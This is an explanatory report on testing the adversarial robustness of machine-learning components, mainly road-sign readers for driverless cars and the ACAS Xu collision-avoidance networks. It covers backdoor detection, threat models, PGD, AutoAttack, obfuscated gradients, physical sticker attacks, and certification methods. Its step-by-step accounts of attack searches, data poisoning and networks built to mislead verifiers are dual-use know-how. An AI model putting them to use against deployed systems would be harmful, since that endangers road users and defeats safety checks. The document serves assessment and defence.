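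A perfect score against one kind of backdoor does not guarantee success against another. In one round with language models, the four best detectors separated clean models from poisoned ones perfectly. The testers then tried them on a set of 12 models that included weaker triggers, which worked less than 95% of the time, and the worst result was about as good as guessing. The sample was small, and in an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker triggers made little difference to most detectors.

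The detectors also raised false alarms, partly because clean models can learn accidental shortcuts that behave like backdoors. The teams usually had example models for tuning their software, but an assessor with a single sign reader may have none. Even when a detector finds a backdoor, no current method can guarantee removing it completely. Reese and colleagues had not seen hidden triggers used in real attacks, so the case for checking is based mainly on what attackers can do in the laboratory.

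Because an assessor can learn so little from the finished model, they need evidence about how the developers made it. The developers should be able to say where every dataset, pre-trained model and code library came from, and who could have changed it. Some large image collections are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker who buys an expired address can replace the pictures there. Developers can guard against later substitutions by recording a digital fingerprint of each file when they check it and rejecting any file that no longer matches.

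Developers can also screen the training data. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a detector that distinguished poisoned sign images from clean ones with over 99% accuracy, but half of the images were poisoned, far more than an attacker may need. Suppose an attacker had poisoned 0.9% of the 39,209 training images and the detector misclassified 1% of each kind. It would flag about 349 poisoned images and 389 clean ones. Developers could discard them all and lose less than 2% of the collection. The harder problem is that the detector was tested on the same kind of poisoning it had trained on, and a real attacker might use another.

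This evidence also goes out of date when a model keeps learning. Vassilev and colleagues describe real poisoning attacks on Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal, which all learned from new data after release. If a car company retrains its sign reader on pictures from its fleet, it needs to check the new data before each update.

### A threat model for a sign reader

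Suppose a company wants to move a driverless car from a test track to public roads. An attacker might want the car to miss a real stop sign, or to brake for one that does not exist. People nearby may not notice the second kind of attack. In a user study in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), only 21% of participants saw the adversarial design as a normal sign.

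The company could begin with these attackers:

| Attacker | Access and knowledge | Likely means | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vandal | A few minutes at the roadside; no knowledge of the model | Covering, turning, defacing or removing a sign, or putting up a false one | Drive the car past such signs on a track |
| Skilled outsider | Several weeks; can observe how a similar car responds | A printed patch designed through queries or on a substitute model | Black-box and transfer tests with a fixed number of queries, then printed patches on a track |
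| Group with a leaked model | Several months; full knowledge of the model and its defences | A patch designed for this model | White-box test by people who try to overcome the defences |
| Dishonest supplier or employee | Training data, labels or code before release | False labels or a hidden trigger | Check origins and fingerprints, relabel a sample of images, and search for triggers |
| Network intruder | The update server or the car's data links | A substituted model or corrupted images | Conventional security test, including an attempt to install an unauthorised model |

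The company should start with the simple attacks in the vandal's row, which are also the cheapest to test. It should also state which attackers it has left out and why. Someone who already controls the brakes, for example, doesn't need to make the car misread a sign, so that case belongs in the car's general security assessment.

The entries depend on how the company uses the car. If it operates a small fleet itself, a skilled outsider may get only a few dozen chances to watch a car respond to an altered sign, so the testers could limit themselves to 50 queries. If it later sells the same car to the public, an attacker can buy one and experiment in a garage, so the company should repeat the test with a limit of 1,000 queries or more.

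## Measuring how easily a component is fooled

Once an assessor has described the attacker, testers can measure how often that attacker would succeed against the component. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still gets right under the strongest attack tried on each. Researchers developed it for small changes to pixels in digital images, so testers need to adapt it for physical changes such as stickers on a stop sign.

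### How much the attacker may change

Testers first decide how far the attacker may alter an input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, call the permitted changes the set of allowed perturbations.

For pictures, the most common set of allowed changes limits the change to each pixel separately. A colour picture stores three brightness values per pixel, each from 0 to 255. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower every value by up to 8. Mathematicians call this an ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") limit because it depends only on the largest single change.

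An ℓ2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. Under a limit of 0.5, with brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change a single value by half its range, or change all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 picture by about 0.009 each, which is 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps.

Researchers chose these limits because a person still sees the same thing in a picture altered so slightly, which leaves no doubt about the correct label, and because the limits make the search for an attack mathematically convenient.

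### Robust accuracy

A model counts as robust on a picture only if it gives the right answer for every change in the set:

robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σᵢ min over δ in S of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

Here n is the number of test pictures, xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ is its correct label, f is the model and δ is a change from the allowed set S. The bracket equals 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a picture scores 0 if any allowed change makes the model answer wrongly. S includes making no change, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered pictures.

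Testers cannot check every possible change to a picture. With a limit of 8/255 on the change to each value, each of the 3,072 values in a small picture can take up to 17 levels, so the number of possible altered pictures has about 3,780 digits. Testers instead search for a damaging change and count the picture as robust if they find none. The robust accuracy they report is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and only a mathematical guarantee can provide a lower limit.

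A weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. An ordinary image classifier on the leaderboard described below has a clean accuracy of 94.78%, which testers who ran no attack would report as its robust accuracy. A competent attack reduces its accuracy to 0%.

### Searching for the worst change

The standard search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It works as follows:

1. Start from the original picture, usually with a small random change.
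2. Compute the gradient, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error.
3. Move every value a small step in the harmful direction.
4. If a value has passed the limit, bring it back to the limit. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat, often 100 times or more, and then start again from other random points.

Goodfellow and colleagues' quick attack on handwritten digits is a single step of this kind. Several steps work better because the harmful direction changes as the picture changes.

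Because the search only looks for nearby improvements, it could still end at a mediocre result. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of five pictures. The searches ended at many different altered pictures, but these were all about equally damaging. They conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better.

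The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own defence, adversarial training, in which developers train a model to classify adversarial inputs correctly. But PGD can fail badly on other models. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identify two causes, one of which is the fixed step size. In their experiments, the attack tended to stop improving early, at a poor result, even when they allowed 1,000 steps.

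The other cause is rounding. Classifiers usually convert their scores into probabilities. If the probability of the correct label is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the computed gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 1,000 would not change its answers, but it could stop the attack from working. Croce and Hein found a published model with almost no usable gradient. When they divided its scores by a constant, the same attack worked much better.

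### Why benchmarks combine attacks

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls, and one of these uses a measure of error that stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by the same positive number. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients, keeps those that help and stops after 5,000 queries. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

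The last rule matters because different attacks succeed on different pictures. Suppose testers try two attacks on 1,000 pictures. The model still classifies 600 correctly under attack A and 550 under attack B, but only 450 under both, because attack A succeeds on 100 pictures where attack B fails. An attacker can use whichever attack works, so the robust accuracy is 45%, not the 55% that testers would report from attack B alone.

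The table shows some of Croce and Hein's results for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories such as ships and frogs. Each figure is the percentage of pictures classified correctly.

| Defence | Clean | PGD, usual error measure | PGD, new error measure | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Developers' own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
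| Controlling Neural Level Sets | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| A model by Pang and colleagues | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

No single attack worked best on all four models. Testers who had used only the first attack would have ranked Pang and colleagues' model far above the others, although other attacks fooled it on every picture. FAB had no effect on k-Winners-Take-All, but random search was very effective against it.

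Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, mostly from recent papers at leading conferences. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of those. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not a definitive one.

### The best published results

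AutoAttack remains the standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists its results alongside any lower figure that someone has obtained with another attack. As of spring 2026, the leading entries were:

| Pictures | Limit on changes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correct answers lost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
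| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 limit of 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 per value | 75.22% | 42.66% | 43% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 categories) | 4/255 per value | 78.62% | 59.68% | 24% |

The last column gives the component's attack success rate, counting only pictures the model classified correctly before the attack. No model on the leaderboard has achieved 99% robust accuracy at 8/255, even with ten categories of tiny pictures, so an assessor who required it would be setting a standard that none of them has met.

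None of the leading CIFAR-10 entries is newer than 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the same model first in June 2026. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting models.

Robustness also lowers accuracy on clean pictures, and the leaderboard makes this loss look small. The leading CIFAR-10 model is about one point less accurate on clean pictures than the ordinary model listed for comparison. But Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the best ordinary models reach 99.5%, so the robust model makes more than twelve times as many mistakes on clean pictures as they do. Part of this gap comes from differences in design. For ImageNet, Bunzel could compare all 30 robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a very similar design, and the robust models were 8.5 points less accurate on average.

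Training a model to resist pixel changes may not help it in bad weather. *RobustBench*, the leaderboard's software guide by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives an example with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary model classified 74.4% of the foggy pictures correctly, while three models trained to resist pixel changes classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, since adversarial training helps on average across the many kinds of disturbance in the same collection.

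### Defences that hid their gradients

Many early defences scored well because they disabled the attack without removing the weakness. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe three ways this happened and how they overcame each.

Some defences process the picture in a way that has no useful gradient. For example, a filter might round every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16. A tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference after rounding, so the computed gradient is zero. But because the rounded picture closely resembles the original, the attacker can run the filter normally when computing the model's answer and pretend that it does nothing when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough to guide the search.

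Other defences use randomness, such as resizing each picture by a random amount before classifying it. A gradient computed for one resizing then doesn't reliably predict how the classifier will respond after the next. To attack such a defence, the attacker computes the gradient for many random resizings and follows the average.

The remaining kind of defence cleans the picture in a long loop of calculations, which can make the gradient vanish or grow too large to use. In response, the attacker rewrites the problem to search only among pictures that the loop would leave unchanged.

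The seven defences that Athalye and colleagues broke all relied on one of these effects. The new attacks reduced the accuracy of four to 0%, and of two others to 5% and 9%. The seventh kept 55% accuracy. The other two defences in the study, which used forms of adversarial training, did not hide their gradients and kept 47% and 15% accuracy.

According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020 and found that similar methods could also break all of them. Researchers already knew about hidden gradients by then, so ignorance of the problem cannot fully explain these failures. Breaking each defence required an attack designed for it, which its developers had not found.

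### Attacks designed for the defence

An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. AutoAttack runs the same way on every model, so it is not adaptive, and RobustBench shows how much this can matter. Four of its entries add a new defence to a model that already had an entry of its own:

| Added defence | Original model | With the defence, under AutoAttack | With the defence, best known attack |
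|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading CIFAR-10 model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another CIFAR-10 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, on the leading RobustBench model for CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable Neural ODE, on a CIFAR-10 model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each defence seems to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but under the best known attack the defended model scores slightly lower than the original. For MeanSparse, the testers approximated the gradient of the added part, much as in the rounding example. For the neural ODE, they designed input changes to fool the original model and used them against the defended one. Testers may have attacked the original models less hard, so the losses are uncertain, but there is no good evidence of a gain. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack figures to name a MeanSparse model as the most robust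 for CIFAR-10, but that model ranks second under the best known attacks.

To limit such errors, RobustBench generally accepts only defences with usable gradients, no randomness and no internal optimisation loop. These rules make the comparison fairer, but a prototype might break all of them. A sign reader that crops each frame at random and then cleans it in an optimisation loop would need an attack designed for it.

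A standard attack can also aim at the wrong result. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) examines defences that give a model extra "dummy" labels. For example, a sign reader might have both a "stop sign" and a "dummy stop sign" label, with the car braking for either. AutoAttack searches for a change to the image that makes any label other than "stop sign" score highest. The dummy label is the easiest to reach, so the attack stops there, but the car still brakes. A tester who then checks what the car would do concludes that the defence worked, although nobody has tried to make the model mistake the stop sign for a speed limit sign.

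Even with a strong attack, a test can overstate how well a defence works if the defence receives information it would not have in use. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) found that the measured benefit of software that guards language models depended on what text the software could read during the test. In one comparison, changing only that text determined whether the benefit was significant in three of four cases or in none. A test of a sign reader would have the same problem if the test program accidentally gave the reader's filter the unaltered picture for comparison. Testers should check that the defence receives only what it would receive on the road.

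Researchers in neighbouring fields have repeated the older mistakes. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that defences meant to protect training data looked better than they were because their developers tested them with fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that developers no longer test most defences for language models against strong adaptive attacks.

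AutoAttack is a sensible first test in a readiness assessment, because if a model fails it, no further attacks are needed. Passing shows only that four general-purpose attacks did not work, so assessors still have to try an attack designed for the model's own defence.

### Signs that the attack was too weak

An assessor who did not run the tests can still look for results that make no sense. Athalye and colleagues list five:

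- A one-step attack works better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
- Random changes fool the model on pictures where the gradient search found nothing.
- A much larger limit on changes does not make the attack more successful.
- The model keeps some accuracy when there is no limit. An attacker could then replace the picture with a completely different one, so accuracy should fall to zero.

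The model by Pang and colleagues clearly shows the black-box sign. Square Attack, which uses no information about the model's internals, reduced its accuracy to 35.8%, while the usual form of PGD left it at 89.5%. Smaller differences are weaker evidence, since Square Attack slightly outperformed the gradient attacks on handwritten digits even against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model.

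A result that stays the same when testers add more steps is harder to interpret. The search may have found nearly the worst change, which is what testers want, or it may be stuck. More steps of the same kind cannot show which, so testers should try a different measure of error, new starting points, an attack without gradients and a larger limit. If accuracy then falls sharply at the original limit, or barely falls at the larger one, the first search was stuck.

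A test that shows none of the five signs may still be a poor one. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise into a network and concluded that the list is not a conclusive test. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that it might miss some cases. A broader checklist by Carlini and colleagues, summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), includes adaptive attacks, a variety of attacks and evidence that each search has converged.

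The attack software may be at fault too. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found that many assessments used unverified code or gave different attacks unequal amounts of computing time. An assessor can check the code by running it on an undefended model. If robust accuracy does not fall to nearly zero, something is wrong with the attack.

### Objects in front of a camera

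These pixel tests do not measure resistance to the stickers on a stop sign. A sticker that turns a white area black changes those pixels by up to 255 steps, almost 64 times the usual ImageNet limit, but the person who places it cannot change the pixels that show the sky or adjust the pattern for each frame. A component that resists pixel attacks may therefore be fooled by stickers, and vice versa.

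The limited evidence suggests that robustness transfers poorly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that adversarial training does not carry over from one type of attack to another. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual limits on pixel changes are unlikely to cover rotating or shifting a picture, though a vandal can turn a sign by hand. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a benchmark that tried nine attacks at 20 strengths on 16 models. The models did worse than random guessing when each was scored on the attack most effective against it.

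Testers therefore need a different set of allowed changes, one that someone could carry out. For a sign, they might allow any printable pattern on up to a tenth of its surface. They also need to specify the distances and angles from which the camera will view the sign, and in what light.

An attacker deals with changing views in the same way as with a random defence, by averaging. The method is called expectation over transformation. The attacker's software simulates the sign with its sticker at many random distances and angles and in different light, computes the gradient for each view, and adjusts the pattern in the direction that increases the average error:

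choose δ to maximise the average over t of L(f(t(x + δ)), y)

Here t is one way of viewing the sign, and L measures the model's error. Eykholt and colleagues designed their stop-sign stickers in much this way, as Brown and colleagues did with their toaster patch.

Averaging over distances helps an attacker choose a better pattern for fooling a moving car. Suppose one pattern raises the model's error by 4 units at 10 metres but lowers it by 3 at 20 metres, while another raises it by 1 at both distances. An attacker using only a photograph taken at 10 metres would choose the first pattern. Averaged over both distances, however, the first raises the error by only 0.5 and the second by 1, so the second is the better choice.

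The sticker test also needs a different score from the pixel test. In the pixel test, the attacker makes a new change for every picture, but a sticker stays the same while the car takes dozens of pictures of it. Testers should record the share of pictures that the model gets wrong for each sign and each pattern. If three patterns cause errors in 20%, 40% and 60% of the pictures of a sign, the score for that sign is 60%, because an attacker would use the most effective pattern.

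Averages over viewing conditions can also hide a danger. A pattern might fail to fool the component in daylight but succeed in almost every frame at dusk. If a tenth of the test frames are at dusk, the average error rate would be only about 10%. The attacker cannot choose how fast the car approaches but can put up the sticker shortly before sunset. Testers should average over the conditions that the attacker cannot control and take the worst result over those that the attacker can.

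The pixel test also does not account for how one printed patch, on a sign or beside it, can fool every passing car that runs the same model. But a printed patch must work despite problems that an image file does not have, such as motion blur and the limits of a printer. A simulation may model these effects wrongly, so testers should use it to select promising patterns, and then print and photograph them.

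Pixel tests are still useful when an attacker can alter the input file directly, as an intruder on a hospital network can with a scan. A limit on pixel changes is a reasonable model of that attack. For a sign reader, pixel tests are mainly an easy way to compare versions during development. The decision about its readiness should be based on tests with patterns that someone could put on a sign.

### What to record

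A single percentage is not enough for another team to repeat the test. RobustBench's records include the model's design, the test pictures, the limit on changes, clean accuracy, the AutoAttack result and the developers' own figure. A prototype needs a fuller record, such as this one for an invented sign reader:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 3.2, with a digital fingerprint of its files and of all software that processes the image first |
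| Test inputs | 1,000 listed pictures of 200 signs, and how the team selected them |
| Allowed changes | Printed pattern on up to 10% of the sign; separately, 8/255 per pixel value |
| Attacker's knowledge | Full access to the model and its defences |
| Attacks | Software version, error measure, number of steps and restarts, query limit, random seeds |
| Adaptive attack | Who designed it, how long they spent, what they tried without success |
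| Definition of success | Any label that would not make the car stop |
| Physical set-up | Printer, paper, camera, distances, angles, measured light, vehicle speed |
| Results | Clean and robust accuracy, and the outcome of every attack on every input |

Small details can change the measured accuracy. Some teams use a limit of 0.031 and others use 8/255, which is about 0.0314, and RobustBench notes the difference. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a quarter of the test images and a reduced set of attacks, and its accuracy figures were about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. Unless readers know about it, a gap of that size could decide a close result.

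The number of inputs matters more. With 1,000 independent pictures and a robust accuracy of 45%, the margin of error from sampling alone is about 3 percentage points either way. Photographs of the same sign are not independent, so the margin for the hypothetical sign reader would be wider.

The outcome for every input is needed to calculate how many inputs survive both of two attacks, though teams may be tempted to leave it out because it takes up the most space. In the earlier example, 600 pictures survived attack A and 550 survived attack B. From those totals alone, the number that survived both could be anything from 150 to 550. If the first team keeps its individual results, another team can run a new attack on the same pictures and calculate the combined figure without repeating the earlier work.

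## Mathematical guarantees of robustness

Testing a model with attacks gives only an upper limit on its robust accuracy, because a better attack might still succeed. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated set alters the model's answer to a given input, so it holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. If a model classifies 40% of the test pictures correctly and has a certificate for each of those correct answers, its robust accuracy is at least 40%. Researchers call this lower limit certified accuracy.

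A program that tries to certify a model's robustness at a given input can find a proof, a counterexample or neither. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) distinguish exact methods, which find a proof or a counterexample given enough time, from conservative ones, which sometimes fail to certify a safe input. A missing certificate does not show that an attack exists, so assessors should count undecided inputs separately from failures.

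### Proving a property of a collision-avoidance network

An early design of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft hardware. Developers therefore tried replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Earlier checks of the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still fail on an input between the simulated ones. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) set out to prove that this prototype would never give certain kinds of bad advice.

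Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each of the 45 networks handles one combination of the previous advice and the time left before the aircraft come too close in height.

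A network has 300 hidden nodes. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If we knew which nodes output zero, the network would reduce to a set of linear equations and inequalities, which standard methods solve quickly. But 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, leaves the nodes undecided while it searches for an input that would produce the forbidden advice. It splits a node into its two cases only when it can't make progress otherwise. Splitting about 10% of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest.

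One property concerns a slow encounter. The other aircraft is 2,000 to 7,000 feet away, 8 to 23 degrees to the right, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. Neither aircraft exceeds 150 feet per second. The previous advice was a weak right turn, and the network should now advise a strong left. Reluplex took nearly 28 hours to prove that it always does. The proof covers every combination of values in those ranges, including any that an attacker might choose.

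Some properties did not hold. When the aircraft are well separated in height and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should repeat that advice or report no conflict. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. Signs of this fault had already appeared in simulations, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it. Another property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the engineers decided that the behaviour was acceptable and the property too strict. Reluplex timed out on five further queries.

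A correct proof can also be weak evidence of safety. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The proof covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with one aircraft flying at least 980 feet per second and the other at least 960. At those speeds the aircraft would meet in less than a second, and in that time the strongest turn would move one of them only about 20 feet sideways. The proof therefore rules out an alarming failure but does not show that the warning comes in time. In the slow encounter, the aircraft have at least six seconds.

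Proofs about single pieces of advice also do not show what happens when an aircraft follows a series of them. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) checked the networks together with the movement of the aircraft and found the combination unsafe.

### Deriving a safe radius from noise

Randomised smoothing works on much larger models because it treats the model as a black box. It makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, uses the model to classify them all and returns the most common answer. This procedure is a new classifier, and the guarantee applies to it, not to the original model.

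It works because a small change to the picture barely moves the cloud of noisy copies. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the vote can shift only so far. Cohen and colleagues calculated the worst possible shift and from it the distance within which the answer cannot change:

radius = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, with brightness running from 0 to 1. The most common answer has a probability of at least p_A, and every other answer has a probability of at most p_B. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose that σ is 0.5 and that a noisy copy of a stop sign has at least a 99% chance of being read correctly. No other answer can then have more than a 1% chance. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, the radius is:

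(0.5 / 2) × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

If an attacker moves the picture by a distance of 0.5, the correct answer keeps at least 91% of the vote. At 1, it keeps at least 63%. At 1.16, the guaranteed share falls to 50%, and another answer could win.

The limit of 1.16 is an ℓ2 distance, so an attacker could change 100 brightness values by about 30 of the 255 steps each, or 1,000 values by about 9 each. An attacker who changed all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour picture equally could change each by less than one step.

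Stickers are far outside this limit. Turning a single white pixel black changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or about 1.73. Covering 20 by 20 white pixels with a black sticker changes the image by a distance of about 35. Certifying robustness to a change that large at the same 99% probability would require noise with a standard deviation of about 15, fifteen times the whole brightness range, which would hide any sign.

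The guarantee is also statistical, because nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network. The program estimates it from a sample of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower limit. If the network gives the same answer for all of 100 copies, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is 0.933, which gives a radius of only 0.75. Raising the limit to 0.99 takes 688 copies, all with the same answer. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per picture, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph, and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong.

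A car could not wait that long, but its program could take a quick vote without calculating a radius. A vote over 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2 metres. The program gave no answer for 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. An attacker can make this happen more often, even within the certified radius, by choosing a change that splits the vote. A test of a smoothed sign reader should therefore count missing answers as well as wrong ones.

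Noise also reduces accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' best ImageNet classifier for a radius of 1 correctly classified 57% of unaltered photographs and had certificates for 37%. Their best for a radius of 3 correctly classified 44% and had certificates for 12%.

### What verification tools can now handle

Verification tools have improved greatly since Reluplex. Researchers run them on the same set of problems in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reports the latest results. Each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries in less than two minutes each. The table shows some results of the winning tool, α,β-CROWN.

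| Networks | Parameters | Queries | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predicting wear in aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign readers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
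| VGG-16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's size alone does not determine whether a tool can verify it. Some of the VGG-16 queries allow changes to only one pixel, which makes a large network easier to verify. The traffic-sign classifiers are much smaller, but no tool proved any property of them. In 36 of the 45 queries, α,β-CROWN showed that the property was false by finding a change within the limit that produced a wrong answer. The classifiers for the two larger image sizes had scored over 95% on ordinary German signs.

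Manufacturers publish little about the size of the models in their vehicles, so a direct comparison is difficult. The tools can handle the aircraft networks in the table. Camera models are harder, and the people who design the competition's problems have had to shrink them. One problem uses a version of YOLO, a well-known object detector, in which a much smaller network replaces the main part. Its input images are only 52 by 52 pixels, while a 1920-by-1080 camera frame has 767 times as many pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 properties of this reduced detector, each of which required only that at least one box still identify the object.

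Developers can instead design a network to be easy to certify. One way, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains, is to limit how fast the network's scores can change. If each score changes by at most 1 per unit of change in the image, and the top score leads by 2, then no change smaller than 1 can alter the answer. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built ImageNet classifiers of this kind with 1 to 2 billion parameters and guarantees that involve no sampling. Large models can therefore be certified, but still only against small changes.

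Certified models are also much less accurate than uncertified ones. Ladner and colleagues describe a recent CIFAR-10 classifier, trained for certification at 8/255 per value, that classifies 57.2% of clean images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.5%. The leading model on RobustBench, which has no certificates, scores 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack.

The tools make mistakes. The competition recorded 94 wrong or unsupported verdicts from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. Other errors may go unnoticed, because the organisers reject a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, 77 more than the winner. The designers of those queries had already removed most images on which an attack worked, so the competition provides little evidence of whether ACT was right. Ladner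 and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

A correct proof may not apply to the software running in an aircraft. Verifiers analyse networks as if arithmetic were exact, but computers round, and the result can depend on the order of the calculations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such details and behave differently once deployed, and these networks misled every verifier tested. Someone has to build such a network on purpose, so the danger comes mainly from dishonest suppliers. Honest developers should still leave a margin for rounding and test the final program on the hardware that will run it.

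### Whether certificates make a model secure

In a 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. Their main point is that a certificate does not show whether the answer is correct. Suppose stickers make a sign reader classify a stop sign as a speed limit, and it gives the same answer for 99% of the noisy copies. Smoothing would certify the wrong answer out to a distance of 1.16. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the certified radius around an altered picture to measure the strength of an attack.

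This is a decisive objection to a car that treats a large radius as evidence that nobody has tampered with the picture. It matters less in a readiness test, where the assessor knows the correct labels and can count only certificates for correct answers. If the sign reader classifies an unaltered sign correctly and certifies that answer within a radius of 1.16, an attacker who stays within that radius cannot change the answer. The ACAS Xu properties avoid the problem because the engineer states which advice is acceptable throughout a region.

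Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search. They recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This is easy for a sign reader, which does not need to report its radius. An attacker who steals the model could calculate the radius but would still have to exceed it, so the guarantee does not depend on secrecy.

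Their objection about coverage is harder to answer. A certificate for one measure of distance may give little protection under another, and the usual measures do not describe a rotated sign. Researchers have begun to certify other kinds of change. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work that extends smoothing to regions of other shapes. In one problem in the 2026 competition, which concerns movements of an indoor robot's camera, the best tools proved 93 of 100 properties. But the movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, and the objection still holds for stickers on road signs.

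These certificates also address only changes to the input of a finished model, and Cullen and colleagues list backdoors and model theft among the attacks left out. A proof about a whole region of inputs partly addresses backdoors because it covers every input in the region, including any with a trigger, whereas a certificate around a clean picture does not cover that picture with a trigger added. Even if someone had poisoned the ACAS Xu training data, no trigger within the ranges of the slow encounter could produce anything other than a strong left turn.

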